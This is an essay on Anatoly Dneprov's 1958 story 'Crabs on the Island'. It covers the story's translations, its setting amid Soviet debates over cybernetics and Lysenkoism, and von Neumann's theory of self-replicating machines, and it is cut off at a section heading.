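# Anatoly Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" and the Idea of Machines That Evolve

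## The story, its author and its publication

"Crabs on the Island" is a science fiction short story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, first printed in Russian in 1958. A military engineer named Cookling takes a small, solar-powered, crab-shaped robot to a barren island on the equator. The robot takes in metal and builds a copy of itself, which then does the same. The copies differ slightly, and Cookling plans to use those differences to develop a weapon. He will let the crabs run out of metal so that they fight for the metal in each other's bodies, then take home the best design. The crabs fight as he planned, but the winner is a lumbering giant instead of the small, fast saboteur he wanted, and it kills him for the metal in his teeth.

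Engineers call such a robot a self-replicating machine, or replicator. It builds a working copy of itself, which can then do the same. A lathe can cut parts for another lathe, but someone has to put them together. Cookling's crabs build complete copies that can build more crabs, so they can spread across the island with no people there.

### Anatoly Dneprov

Dneprov was the pen name of Anatoly Petrovich Mitskevich, who was born on 17 November 1919 in Ekaterinoslav, now the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The pen name presumably comes from the Dnieper, the river that runs through the city. He died in Moscow in October 1975, but sources disagree on the day. *Anatolij Dněprov*, an entry in a Czech database of animated film, gives 7 October and cites a 1995 encyclopedia of science fiction by Ondřej Neff and Jaroslav Olša. EntityFacts' *Anatoly Dneprov*, a page that republishes data from the volunteer-edited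 Wikidata, gives 11 October. The first date is safer to use because a printed reference work supports it.

His scientific career is less certain. Larque Press, a small publisher that writes about old magazines, calls him a "distinguished physicist" at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences but gives no source. EntityFacts lists him as a student at the physics faculty of Moscow State University, but names his employer as the Institute of World Economy and International Relations, an Academy institute that studied economics and foreign policy. The two descriptions could both be true at different times, or someone may have combined the separate facts that he was a physicist and that he worked at an Academy institute into a grander claim. None of these accounts records any military service, which is relevant because the story involves officers and weapons tests.

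The fiction is better documented. Dneprov's favourite subject was cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In Soviet use, the term also covered computing. His story "Shipwreck" came out in May 1958, six months before "Crabs on the Island". His first collection, published in 1960, took its title from "The Maxwell Equations", which Larque Press considers his best-known story. *Russian and Soviet Science Fiction in English Translation* (Terra and Philmus, 1991), a bibliography for scholars who do not read Russian, lists eleven of his stories as available in English by 1990.

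Philosophers remember Dneprov for a different story, "The Game" (1961), in which 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium pass ones and zeros to each other according to written rules. After some hours they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, though none of them knows Portuguese or understands what they have been doing. Their professor concludes that simulating thought is not the same as thinking, an argument very close to the "Chinese room" that John Searle published in 1980. "The Game" and "Crabs on the Island" both follow a single mechanism step by step, and each has a man who knows what is going on and enjoys keeping it from the others.

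### Publication and translations

The story's Russian title, *Kraby idut po ostrovu*, means roughly "Crabs are walking across the island". It first appeared in the eleventh issue of 1958 of *Znanie—Sila* ("Knowledge Is Power"), a popular science magazine, where it filled five pages. Cybernetics had only recently become respectable in the Soviet Union. An anthology called *Doroga v sto parsekov* ("The Road of a Hundred Parsecs") reprinted the story in 1959, and some English-language readers have mistaken that book for the first printing. *Crabs Take Over the Island*, on the review blog Schlock Value, makes this mistake. Translated SF's *Russian Science Fiction, 1969*, a catalogue entry for an American anthology that included the story, gives the correct year, 1958.

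Three English versions of the story came out in 1968, each under a different title, which has made it harder to look up.

| English title | First printing (all 1968) | Translator | Later printings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Crabs on the Island" | *The Molecular Cafe*, an anthology from Mir Publishers, Moscow | Not credited | |
| "The Island of the Crabs" | *International Science Fiction*, June | James J. Karambelas | *Other Worlds, Other Seas* (1970) |
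| "Crabs Take Over the Island" | *Soviet Literature*, no. 5 | George Yankovsky (some catalogues say Helen Saltz Jacobson) | *Russian Science Fiction, 1969*; *Science Fact/Fiction* (1974) |

The Mir anthology opened with a preface by Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, the most famous Soviet science fiction writers, and credited no translators, according to Big Sky Library's *The Molecular Cafe*. The 1974 book was an American school textbook. One commenter at Schlock Value used it in the last year of high school, in 1979.

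Yankovsky is more likely than Jacobson to have translated the third version, and the disagreement is probably due to a cataloguing slip. SF in Translation's *Russian—Serbian*, a long list of translated fiction, credits the 1969 printing to Jacobson, and Translated SF credits Jacobson with translating the whole anthology. But Terra and Philmus describe the anthology's translations as separately attributed, and they identify its crab story as a reprint from *Soviet Literature*, a Moscow monthly that used various translators. The textbook, which took the story from the same anthology, names Yankovsky. SF in Translation also lists the 1969 printing as "The Island of the Crabs", a title that the book did not use, so the entry seems to combine two versions.

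The versions of the story differ in small ways that matter to anyone calculating with its numbers. They give different figures for how many crabs Bud, the narrator, puts out of action at one point. The Mir translation has the ship lying "a mile or so" from the shore, while the Bulgarian one, Dneprov's *Раци плъзват из острова*, has it about two kilometres away. A Soviet author would have written in metric units, so the miles, yards and pounds of the English text are most likely rounded conversions. The ship's captain is Gale in the Mir version and Hale in Yankovsky's. Russian often writes a foreign H with the letter for G, so both translators could have been working from the same name. The quotations below come from the Mir translation unless another is named.

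### Ten crates on a beach

Cookling and Bud land with ten crates from a schooner called the *Dove*. The Admiralty has sent them, and nobody has told Bud why. They have met before, at a firing ground, both in uniform. Cookling outranks Bud, and Bud loathes him. Cookling pays the sailors and asks them to remind the captain to come back in twenty days.

When Bud asks why they are there, Cookling rubs his neck, as he always does before lying, and says they have come to check the theories of an English scientist whose name he can't remember. The scientist turns out to be Charles Darwin. Bud takes this as an insult, but Cookling insists that he means it and bursts out laughing, "displaying a mouthful of false teeth", a detail Dneprov does not dwell on here.

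The island is round and under two miles across, so it covers about three square miles at most. It has a sandy beach, a low plateau and some parched shrubs. The first crate holds a tent, tools, tinned food and fresh water, and the second a luggage barrow. The next seven hold only metal: bars, slabs, cubes and balls of iron, copper and zinc. The two men spend three days wheeling it to places around the island that Cookling has marked on a map. Some heaps contain all three metals and some only one, and Bud has to bury part of the load. He does not know why. In hindsight, Cookling is laying out a habitat in which metal is the food, with rich patches, poor patches and some food that is hidden.

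The tenth crate is the lightest. It holds a metal crab packed in sawdust, felt and oiled paper. The crab weighs no more than ten pounds and has six big jointed claws, eyes in front and behind, and two pairs of thin tentacles that reach into its mouth. It has a small curved mirror on its back, with a dark red crystal at the centre. It looks like a child's toy to Bud. Cookling calls it "a dangerous toy" and has him put it on the sand to warm up. After a couple of minutes the mirror begins to turn towards the sun. When Bud stands up and his shadow falls on the crab, it walks back into the light, then goes down to the water to drink.

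By this point three or four of the twenty days have passed, so the rest of the story, including all of the evolution, has to happen in a little over two weeks.

### The first copies and what they are for

The next morning there are two crabs. In Karambelas's translation, as Larque Press quotes it, Cookling squats on the sand chortling while Bud shouts at him to explain where the second one came from. "It was born! It was born during the night!" Cookling answers. The first crab has found a heap of ingots and used the metal to build another crab. Cookling sees nothing miraculous in this, because machine tools already make parts for machine tools and he has only built a machine that does the whole job. Soon both crabs are building more crabs, and then their copies do the same.

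Bud learns the military purpose only now. An army could release a few crabs in enemy territory, where they would cut up tanks and guns to make more crabs. The enemy would lose its weapons within days. Bud asks what would stop the crabs from crossing back and doing the same to the side that released them. In Schlock Value's retelling, Cookling puts the problem off because this is only a trial.

The crabs quickly use up the metal, go looking for more, and find the men's tinned food, among other things. The first fighting breaks out over zinc.

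Cookling, who made the crabs, has been waiting for them to devour one another when metal runs short, though a widespread summary of the story says this horrifies him. Once the loose metal is gone, he brings in cobalt, which makes them attack each other in earnest, and from then on every crab is raw material for the others. This is what he meant on the first day by testing Darwin. He knows his original crab is not the best possible, and he would rather let a war on a beach improve it than spend his own time redesigning it in a laboratory.

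### How the contest is supposed to work

The method depends on inherited variation, which means differences between individuals that are passed on to their copies. No crab is an exact copy of the one that built it, and it passes its peculiarities on to the crabs it builds. Many differences are not inherited. A crab that happens to find a buried ingot will do better than its neighbours that day, but its copies will not inherit that advantage. If a crab has longer legs than its neighbours, and its copies do too, the advantage can build up over generations. Each crab has a single parent, so two useful peculiarities that arise in separate lines never combine in one machine, as they can in animals that breed in pairs.

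Some of these peculiarities help a crab leave more copies of itself. Biologists call the number of surviving copies that an individual leaves in a given environment its fitness. The everyday sense of the word, strong and quick, is a poor guide to this, as Dneprov's best episode shows. At one stage small, light, agile crabs overrun the island. They outmanoeuvre everything else, and for about a day they look like the winners. They are light because their ancestors lost the batteries that store the sun's energy, so they stop moving at sunset. The big crabs still have their batteries, and they eat the small ones in the dark.

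Suppose a small crab builds four copies of itself between dawn and dusk, while a big crab builds one. The small crab appears well ahead at dusk, but if the big crabs eat it and all four copies overnight, its fitness is zero and the big crab's is one. Fitness also depends on the environment. The same small crabs would take over in a place with no night or no big crabs.

Natural selection occurs when individuals with some inherited trait leave more copies than the rest, without anyone choosing among them, and the trait spreads. In artificial selection, a breeder decides which individuals reproduce. A pigeon fancier who wants small, fast birds breeds only the small, fast ones. Cookling wants a small, fast crab, but he doesn't choose which crabs reproduce. He supplies the island, the metal and the motive for fighting, and the fights determine which crabs are copied. This is natural selection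 in a setting he arranged, and he seems to have assumed that it would favor the same crabs he would have chosen.

### The giants and the end of the experiment

The large crabs go on growing after the small ones are gone. The men move their remaining food and water into the sea to keep it out of the crabs' reach, but the crabs are developing longer legs. The men are most puzzled that the crabs ignore Bud and keep coming after Cookling.

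The crabs kill Cookling for the small amount of metal in his mouth, a detail introduced on the first page. Schlock Value describes it as metal fillings, while the Mir translation gives him a mouthful of false teeth, but the logic is the same either way. All the other metal on the island is now inside crabs that can defend themselves. The crabs have no malice toward him and don't know who he is, but they go after any metal within reach, so sooner or later they will go after his.

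Bud, starving and short of water, collapses. One of the last things he sees is an enormous crab whose open mouth takes up almost half its body.

The translations end differently. In Yankovsky's, Bud regains consciousness aboard the schooner, and Captain Hale asks whether to load the enormous machine lying on the beach. The story ends with Bud's answer: "I said I didn't think there was any need to." Schlock Value reads this in two ways. In the darker reading, there is no need to fetch the crabs because they will soon evolve a way off the island. In the plainer one, the experiment has failed, the man who devised it is dead, and nobody has any use for what it produced. The plainer reading fits the scene better, because the captain mentions one machine, which is lying down, and an escape would need a population that is still copying itself.

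The darker reading nevertheless appears in accounts of the plot. A blog post by Sokol (2023) describes robots that are sent to an island to do construction work, eat everything there and begin to replicate beyond it. Dneprov's text contains no construction work, and the crab stays on the island when the *Dove* comes back for Bud.

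## Cybernetics and Darwinism in the Soviet Union of 1958

Dneprov drew on cybernetics and Darwinism, which had very different standing in the Soviet Union when "Crabs on the Island" appeared in November 1958. Soviet journalists and philosophers had called cybernetics an American fraud only five years before, but its supporters had since won the argument. Genetics and ordinary Darwinism were still opposed by Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist backed by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Lysenko denied that members of the same species compete with one another, but the crabs in Dneprov's story do so almost constantly.

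### The campaign against cybernetics

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics in a 1948 book. The writer Boris Agapov made an early Soviet attack on it in 1950, after *Time* magazine had shown Harvard's Mark III computer on its cover with two arms and a military cap. *Anatoly Ivanovich Kitov* (Shilov and Kitov, 2021) reprints Agapov's article and several later ones. The book is about a Soviet computer pioneer, and his son was one of its two editors, so it is more reliable for the old articles than for its praise of Kitov.

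Agapov wrote a good deal about war. He relayed a Reuters report from Ottawa in which a Dr Solandt promised that robots would replace infantrymen, much as the tank had replaced the horse. The robots would fire guns, fly aircraft, take orders by radio and stay calm under heavy shelling. Agapov thought American warmongers were spreading such tales to reassure soldiers who did not want to fight.

The psychologist Mikhail Yaroshevsky went further in a 1952 article that called cybernetics a "science" of obscurantists. He wrote that every schoolchild knows the cleverest calculating machine is simpler than a single cell, because a cell feeds, reproduces and has the beginnings of sensation. He also thought it obvious that machines could not design and improve other machines. He claimed that capitalists wanted robots to replace workers who strike, and an "unfeeling metal monster" to replace pilots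 who refuse to bomb women in rice fields. Six years later, Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" described metal machines that feed and reproduce, and whose descendants change in design without an engineer.

Yaroshevsky and a contributor who signed himself "Materialist" objected to comparing machines with brains and whole societies, but none of these writers objected to computers themselves. Yaroshevsky praised the Soviet ones, and "Materialist" admired machines that could do a week of a skilled mathematician's work in minutes or seconds. According to T-invariant (2023), an online science magazine, Soviet ideologists also disliked Wiener's claim that information is neither matter nor energy, since official philosophy held that everything is material. They suspected that technicians were seeking a share in running the country.

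Historians disagree about how much harm the campaign against cybernetics did. Cosmonaut's *Soviet Cybernetics* (2022) notes that a philosophical dictionary of 1954 called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience". Krushanov (2021), in *K istorii kibernetiki v SSSR*, wants to revise the usual view that Soviet philosophers persecuted it. Anatoly Kitov's career fits a milder view of the campaign. An army officer, he lectured in favour of cybernetics at Moscow University in 1953, when the attacks were at their height, and in 1954 he was setting up the Defence Ministry's first computing centre. A geneticist who had defended genetics in 1948 could not have expected such a career.

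### The defence of 1955 and its limits

From 1953 to 1955, Kitov and the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov lectured on cybernetics at any institute that would host them, including Moscow University's biology faculty. One of Kitov's former subordinates recalled that Kitov then prepared an article and invited Lyapunov and the mathematician and Academician Sergei Sobolev to sign it with him. *Voprosy filosofii* ("Problems of Philosophy"), the country's main philosophy journal, published it in 1955. A Czech version, *Základní rysy kybernetiky* (Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov, 1956), followed.

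The three men presented cybernetics as a union of information theory, computer theory and automatic control theory. They relied most on the idea of feedback, in which a controller receives signals about the state of the thing it controls and uses them to correct its next command. They quoted Wiener's awkward sentence about information and matter, then explained that he meant only that a machine's abilities come from the program a person gives it.

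They were blunter about the critics, writing that talk of pseudoscience often hid ignorance and that some Soviet philosophers had made a serious mistake. They even thought people in the West might have deliberately misrepresented cybernetics so that Soviet engineers would neglect it. There is no reason to believe this, but it was a clever argument in 1955 because it let philosophers who had opposed cybernetics see supporting it as patriotic.

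In 1955 Sobolev and his colleagues defended cybernetics but agreed with its critics that a machine could never improve itself. They wrote that the human brain constantly improves itself, and that a computer could no more replace it than an excavator could replace the hands.

Three years later, two of the same authors, Sobolev and Lyapunov, were less sure. In *Kybernetika a přírodověda* (1959), a Czech translation of their 1958 article in *Voprosy filosofii*, they compared human thought to an endless straight line and the machine to a segment of it. A segment can be long enough to include any given point, but no segment includes the whole line. Similarly, engineers could have a machine perform any particular mental act, but probably never all of them. Sobolev and Lyapunov preferred to find out what machines could do rather than set limits without evidence.

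Russian translations of Wiener's *Cybernetics* and his popular book on cybernetics and society came out in 1958, ten years after the original *Cybernetics*. According to the publisher's summary of Gerovitch's *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, a history of Soviet cybernetics, reformers in this period treated the field as an innocent victim of Stalinism and hoped to use it to remake Soviet science. Officials praised it as "science in the service of communism" in the early 1960s. Dneprov's story came before this praise, when cybernetics was new and permitted but not yet an official slogan. A year later, even the *Great Medical Encyclopedia* had an entry on it. The entry, written by Shreyder and published in an American government translation as *Cybernetics* (1960), opens by defining the field as the science of the general laws of control.

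By then, Soviet scientists were also interested in robot weapons. Sobolev and Lyapunov wrote that a commander needs a formal description of how his enemy behaves, especially when computers control the weapons. Between 1956 and 1960, a group of young mathematicians at Kitov's computing centre simulated tank battles on real terrain. That work was secret, and Dneprov probably knew nothing of it. But he could set a trial of self-guided weapons on a beach without seeming eccentric, and newspapers had already taught his readers to expect Westerners to be running it.

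### Tortoises, the homeostat and the crab

The crab first turns its mirror to the sun and walks out of Bud's shadow. A reader who followed cybernetics might have recognised this behaviour from the "tortoises", two small wheeled robots that the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built in Bristol in 1948 and 1949. Each had a light sensor, a bump sensor, two motors and a circuit with only two valves, the glass tubes used before transistors.

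With a charged battery, a tortoise crept towards a moderate light and turned away from a very bright one. As the battery ran down, the bright light stopped repelling it. Grey Walter put a bright lamp in a hutch that contained a charger, so a tortoise with a low battery went in, recharged and came out again. This behaviour followed from a simple rule about light and a change in the battery, without anyone specifically programming a trip to the hutch.

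Sobolev and Lyapunov mentioned "electronic tortoises" in a single sentence, as well-known devices that could imitate the simplest animal behaviour. Soviet engineers built their own tortoises in the late 1950s, but it is less clear which ones were running before Dneprov wrote his story.

Like Grey Walter's tortoise, the crab is attracted to light and stores power. Its mirror collects energy directly, so it needs no hutch and no person to pay for the electricity. No real cybernetic animal was this independent of its maker, and Grey Walter could end an experiment by switching off the lamp. The larger difference is that a tortoise never made anything. Grey Walter's workshop had to replace its worn parts, and it had no descendants to inherit a bad circuit. Dneprov took a toy that people had already built and added the ability to reproduce, which nobody had built.

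The homeostat, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in the late 1940s, comes closer to Cookling's method. Sobolev and Lyapunov discussed it at much greater length than the tortoises. As they described it, the homeostat returns to a stable state after something disturbs it. If it cannot do so with its present wiring, it switches the wiring completely at random, and repeats this until some arrangement works. They wrote that the machine can therefore find a way of operating that its designer did not foresee.

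The article appeared about six months before the story, and that last remark could also describe the giant crab. But the island is more dangerous than the homeostat in two ways. Ashby chose stability as the test of success in advance, and the homeostat stopped searching once it was stable. Cookling set no such test, and the search on his island continues as long as there are crabs to eat.

### Lysenko and the hares

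Lysenko had risen under Stalin by promising quick improvements in crops. In August 1948, with Stalin's approval, he announced victory over genetics at a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy, and geneticists across the country lost their laboratories and their jobs. T-invariant stresses that the campaign against cybernetics was very different. Lysenko's followers were fighting for power inside science, making officials promises they could not keep and using ideology to get rid of their rivals.

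By 1958 Lysenko had lost some of his power but still had considerable influence. About three hundred scientists had signed a letter against him in 1955, and he gave up the presidency of the agricultural academy the next year. He still ran the Institute of Genetics in Moscow, and Khrushchev liked him. In December 1958, a month after Dneprov's story came out, *Pravda* published an attack on the *Botanical Journal*, whose editors had been printing criticism of Lysenko. The authorities then replaced the editors.

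Lysenko's critics had objected, among other things, to his view of competition. Charles Darwin had argued that the struggle for existence is usually most severe between members of the same species, because they need the same food and live in the same places. Lysenko rejected this from the 1940s on. He said that wolves eat hares, but hares eat grass, not each other. He thought Darwin had taken the idea of a struggle within species from the economist Thomas Malthus, and that bourgeois biologists kept promoting it because it made capitalism look natural.

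The remark about hares is true but irrelevant. Two hares on a small patch of grass compete even if they never touch, because neither can eat what the other has eaten. Dneprov's crabs compete in the same way for the ingots before they start attacking each other.

Lysenko applied his theory to the forest belts that Stalin ordered for the southern steppe in 1948. He had acorns sown in tight clusters, expecting the seedlings to defend one another against weeds and the surplus ones to die off for the good of the rest. A great many of these plantings failed.

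He was equally confident about heredity. He believed that changed conditions alter an organism's heredity in a useful direction and that the organism passes the improvement on. His theory did not require chance errors or large numbers of failures. The crabs' differences, by contrast, come from imperfect copying, and most of the crabs end up as raw material.

### How cyberneticians sheltered genetics

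Lysenko's allies ran many of the biology journals, so geneticists had trouble publishing in them. Some of the geneticists' best help came from mathematicians. Lyapunov invited them to his cybernetics seminar at Moscow University, and in 1958 he launched a series of volumes, *Problemy kibernetiki* ("Problems of Cybernetics"), that was open to work on heredity and evolution. Lysenko's allies had little influence over the series because it was a mathematical publication on a subject the army wanted. Ivan Schmalhausen, an evolutionary biologist who had lost his post in 1948, began to describe natural selection in terms of control and feedback.

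In their article, for example, Sobolev and Lyapunov defined genetics as the study of how an organism's germ cells store and copy hereditary information and use it to build a body. They located that information in nucleic acid in the chromosomes, and estimated that one molecule carries about as much information as a thick book. This was up-to-date genetics, nearly all of which Lysenko rejected.

They then turned to the claim that organisms mainly inherit useful changes, which they said had some following among biologists. They did not mention Lysenko. They argued that if the claim were true, information about the state of the body would have to travel from its organs to its germ cells. Nobody had found such a flow, and no Lamarckian (someone who believes that characteristics acquired during life can be inherited) had even thought to look for one. A scientist who kept this in mind would stop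 talking about directed development without selection.

The argument shows that the other side needed to provide evidence for the flow, not that the flow is impossible. Its strength was that it turned a quarrel about loyalty to Soviet biology into a technical question about a channel. An engineer with no opinion on genetics could see that a message needs a channel to travel through.

### Was the story about Lysenko?

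In this context, a story about near-identical machines that fight to the death and change through copying errors looks like a provocation. Cookling even invokes Darwin, and the story came out when defenders of genetics were using cybernetics as cover.

This reading is an inference from the story's date and plot. No statement by Dneprov supports it, nor does any established critical tradition. Two things count against it.

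The story also works as orthodox propaganda. Lysenko said that the struggle within species was a capitalist fantasy projected onto nature. Here a Western officer projects it onto machines, and it kills him. An editor who believed everything Lysenko wrote could have approved the story without hesitation. Dneprov may have intended this, or he may have been thinking about weapons rather than competition within species.

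The crabs have no germ cells and carry no separate instructions for building offspring. Each one copies its own body in its current state, so a crab that lost a battery in a fight would build copies without batteries. Sobolev and Lyapunov could not find this flow of information from body to offspring in animals. On this point the crabs are closer to Lamarck than to modern genetics, which is odd if Dneprov meant them as a defence of genetics. But the changes they inherit are as likely to be damage as improvement, so Darwinian selection still has to sort them.

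Dneprov follows Darwin on competition and selection but is careless about heredity. He seems to have written the story more as a physicist interested in Darwin's logic than as a participant in the biologists' fight. It would still have pleased the geneticists who read it.

### Where the self-copying machine came from

The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself by 1948, when he lectured on the subject in California. The dates of the Russian texts make it less likely that Dneprov got the idea from him. A Russian edition of *Automata Studies*, an American collection, came out in 1956, but von Neumann's paper in it was about getting reliable results from unreliable parts. The California lecture appeared in Russian only in 1960, in a small book with Alan Turing's essay on whether machines can think.

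| Text | Year in Russian | What it offered on machines that copy themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Yaroshevsky's attack | 1952 | A denial that machines reproduce or improve other machines |
| Sobolev and colleagues | 1955 | Nothing; machines cannot improve themselves |
| *Automata Studies* | 1956 | Von Neumann on unreliable parts; Ashby on selection as a way to solve problems |
| Wiener's *Cybernetics* | 1958 | No chapter on the subject until the English edition of 1961 |
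| Sobolev and Lyapunov | 1958 | Von Neumann's name, in connection with automata |
| Von Neumann's lecture | 1960 | The theory itself |

A reader in 1958 could learn from Russian publications that von Neumann had a theory of automata, that random changes plus selection can solve a problem, and that a respectable psychologist had once thought self-made machines too silly to discuss. None of these documented sources leads directly to the crabs in Dneprov's story, and their availability doesn't prove what he read.

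More was available in English-language magazines. In April 1955 the mathematician John Kemeny explained von Neumann's machine in *Scientific American* and asked whether such machines could evolve. He suggested allowing small random changes in the copied instructions and limiting the supply of materials so that the machines would have to compete, even to the point of killing one another. In the magazine's October 1956 issue, Edward Moore proposed "artificial living plants" that would sit on a sea coast, run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from materials around them. Together, the two articles contain most of Cookling's experiment, including its setting on a beach.

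We can only guess whether Dneprov saw either article. He had some scientific training, Soviet research libraries took American magazines, and Soviet popular science magazines regularly retold foreign news with little detail about its source. The strongest evidence that he didn't borrow directly is that the crabs lack the best-known feature of von Neumann's design, a stored description that the machine copies along with its body. Kemeny explained that feature clearly, so someone who had read him carefully would probably have used it. Someone who had read a short Russian digest, or heard about the idea from a colleague, might well have picked up only the idea of machines making machines and fighting over the parts.

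Dneprov may also have thought of evolving machines himself. The English writer Samuel Butler had speculated in 1863, long before anyone had a computer, that machines were evolving by a Darwinian process of their own. Cookling's own argument starts from ordinary machine tools. A physicist who liked to work out where a mechanism would lead could have developed the story's idea from those, *On the Origin of Species*, a few newspaper paragraphs on robot soldiers and a photograph of a mechanical tortoise creeping towards a lamp.

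## How a machine can build a copy of itself

Cookling defends his crab by pointing out, correctly, that machine tools already make parts for machine tools. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) mentions home-built lathes, drill presses and milling machines that people made with simpler tools.

But in each of those workshops, a person read the drawings, decided what to cut next, fetched the metal and bolted the pieces together. A machine that does the whole job also has to handle assembly and control, and Cookling's analogy doesn't explain how it could do either.

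He also skips an older objection, that a machine must be more complicated than anything it makes. A press that stamps out spoons, for example, is more complicated than a spoon, because it needs both a die with the spoon's shape and the machinery for stamping. If this were true of all makers, each crab would build a simpler crab, and after a few generations the crabs would no longer work. Von Neumann remarked that this view and its opposite can both seem obvious, since machine tools make things simpler than themselves, but living things produce offspring as complicated as they are, and sometimes more so. The design he worked out to reconcile the two views is still the standard one for a self-replicating machine.

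### A constructor, a copier and a controller

Von Neumann presented the design in lectures in 1948 and 1949. After his death, the philosopher Arthur Burks combined some of the lectures with an unfinished manuscript into *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). The machine floats on a surface among an unlimited supply of loose parts, and all it does is pick parts up and join them. Burks reconstructed the list of parts from audience members' notes and memories. Four of the eight kinds handle signals. The others are a rigid girder, a "muscle" that shrinks to nothing when a signal reaches it, a part that welds and a part that cuts. The machine can identify a part by touching it and sending a signal. For instance, a girder does not carry the signal, and a muscle contracts.

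The instructions are a piece of hardware too, a long chain of girders. An extra girder sticking out at a joint stands for 1 and a bare joint for 0, so the chain works like punched tape. For any machine X that the parts can form, there is a chain that describes how to build it, which von Neumann wrote as φ(X). This is the stored description, and three units work on it:

- The constructor, A, reads φ(X) and builds X from the loose parts, using up the chain as it goes.
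- The copier, B, takes any chain, uses it up and produces two chains identical to it.
- The controller, C, switches the other two on and off in the right order.

C first has B turn φ(X) into two copies. It then has A build X from one of them. Finally it ties the other copy to X and cuts the pair loose. So far X could be anything, a toaster for example. Von Neumann's last move was to let X be the machine itself, A + B + C:

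(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The three units can reproduce only together. Burks noticed that if B makes only two copies of the chain, the parent uses up one and gives away the other, so it can never reproduce again and the number of machines able to reproduce stays at one. If B makes three copies, the parent keeps one, and two machines can then reproduce. Cookling would have needed the three-copy version, since his crabs have to increase in number.

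Von Neumann's machine can also make a by-product. If the chain describes A + B + C together with another device D, the machine builds a D each time it copies itself. An engineer who wanted a weapon could make D the weapon and leave the copying machinery alone. Cookling's crab has no D and does its damage by eating metal to make more crabs, so he can't alter the weapon without altering how the crab reproduces.

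The most common argument against a machine that can copy itself is that copying would require an infinite regress of descriptions. According to this argument, the machine needs a description of itself to build a copy. The description is part of the machine, so it must include a description of the description, and so on without end. The argument appears in the "Theoretical Background" section of *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), a NASA study that included a self-copying factory for the Moon.

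Von Neumann's machine avoids the regress because φ(A + B + C) describes A, B and C but not itself. The offspring still gets a description, because B copies the chain link by link without interpreting it, as a photocopier copies a page. The machine uses the same chain in two ways, as something to copy and as instructions to carry out. Von Neumann also avoided a circular definition by specifying A, B and C to work for any X, and only then choosing an X that contained them.

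Von Neumann moved the design onto a grid at the suggestion of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, and could then put numbers on the difficulty. Each square of the grid is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its four neighbours. In one early scheme, a machine that fills a rectangle of N squares needs a description at least 2N + 12 squares long. The description is more than twice the size of the machine, so it cannot fit inside. Von Neumann attached it to the outside and relied on B to copy it, since B has a fixed size and can copy a chain of any length.

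Living cells use their genes in the same two ways. A cell reads its DNA to make proteins, which build and run the cell, and it copies the DNA for its daughter cells without interpreting it. Von Neumann lectured on this arrangement some years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953.

He concluded that the old objection about spoons is true of machines below a certain level of complexity, which can make only things simpler than themselves, and false of machines above it. He measured complexity by counting parts, for want of a better measure. He guessed that the threshold was "in the millions" of parts for machines built from one or two dozen simple kinds of part, but admitted that he had no good estimate. Kemeny's *Scientific American* article gave a much lower minimum of 32,000. Freitas and Merkle report that the British geneticist Lionel Penrose complained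 even about that, since the box would have to hold tape, pencils, erasers, motors and vacuum tubes.

If Cookling's ten-pound (4.5-kilogram) crab had 32,000 parts, they would weigh an average of a seventh of a gram each. If it had a million, they would average less than five milligrams. Nobody in 1958 was building anything like that, although the comparison is loose because both totals depend on what counts as a part.

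### Copying by inspection

A crab compares the new crab it is building with its own body, part by part, instead of reading a description from a tape. It stops when the two match or nearly match. Copying by self-inspection saves the designer from having to write a description, but von Neumann considered the method and decided against it.

His reason in 1949 was practical. The parts of a machine connect in every direction, so an inspector easily loses track of which ones it has already listed, whereas a chain has a beginning, an end and one order in between. He also thought any device for copying an object would first have to turn it into a description and then build from that, so the designer might as well supply the description at the start.

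In his manuscript of 1952–53, von Neumann gave a deeper reason for copying a machine from a stored description instead of by inspection. To find out what state a part is in, the inspector has to stimulate it and see how it reacts. If the machine is running, the stimulus can spread and change other parts, and the inspector may then copy a machine it has altered. A stored description is inactive, so it can be read safely any number of times.

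Von Neumann also thought, but did not prove, that a machine that copied itself without a description would probably run into a contradiction like the paradox that the French mathematician Jules Richard described in 1905. The paradox starts with a numbered list of every rule, definable in words, that assigns 0 or 1 to each whole number. We then define a new rule that gives, for each number n, the opposite of what the nth rule gives. The new rule differs from every rule on the list in at least one place, yet it should be on the list because we defined it in words.

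Richard Laing, an American computer scientist, showed in a series of papers in the 1970s that a machine can build a copy of itself by inspecting its own parts. Laing's machines, as Freitas and Merkle describe them, are chains of molecule-like parts that slide along one another and detect changes in each other's state. In the procedure given in *Theoretical Background*, the parent has no description of itself, only a wired-in routine for building a small analyser. The analyser travels over the parent and reports the type and position of each part. The parent uses these reports to build a duplicate.

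This also answers the objection that an eye cannot see itself. The analyser inspects the parent, including the wiring that makes analysers, so the offspring can make its own analyser without one ever having to be inspected. Two other computer scientists, C. Y. Lee and James Thatcher, had already found a halfway method in the 1960s. Their machine carries a description of most of itself in its circuits and works out the rest from what those circuits produce.

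So the crab's way of copying is logically possible. It is much harder for a crab than for one of Laing's chains, because Laing chose parts that an analyser can identify without taking the machine apart. The crab's eyes are on the outside. It could measure the length of a claw, but two coils that look alike can have different numbers of turns, and it could learn little about a battery without opening it. The control circuits would be the hardest to inspect, since a small fault there is almost invisible and can change everything the crab does.

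Laing's work suggests that a working machine can get around some of this by inspecting a second machine of the same kind that is switched off. Dneprov's small crabs would suit this method well because they stop moving after sunset.

The NASA group still preferred a stored program for any real hardware, because the alternatives are more complicated. A crude form of the stored program appeared long before computers. Taylor (2024), in *An Afterword to “Rise of the Self-Replicators”*, describes an 1833 scheme by John Adolphus Etzler, a German inventor in America, for machines that would cast goods from moulds and also cast more machines and more moulds. Taylor compares the mould to von Neumann's tape. It is hard to see how a machine could hold a mould of its whole self, but a group of machines could divide the moulds among them. Cookling would also have done better with moulds, because a claw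 cast from a good mould would be straight even if the parent's claw was bent.

### What a crab could make from its diet

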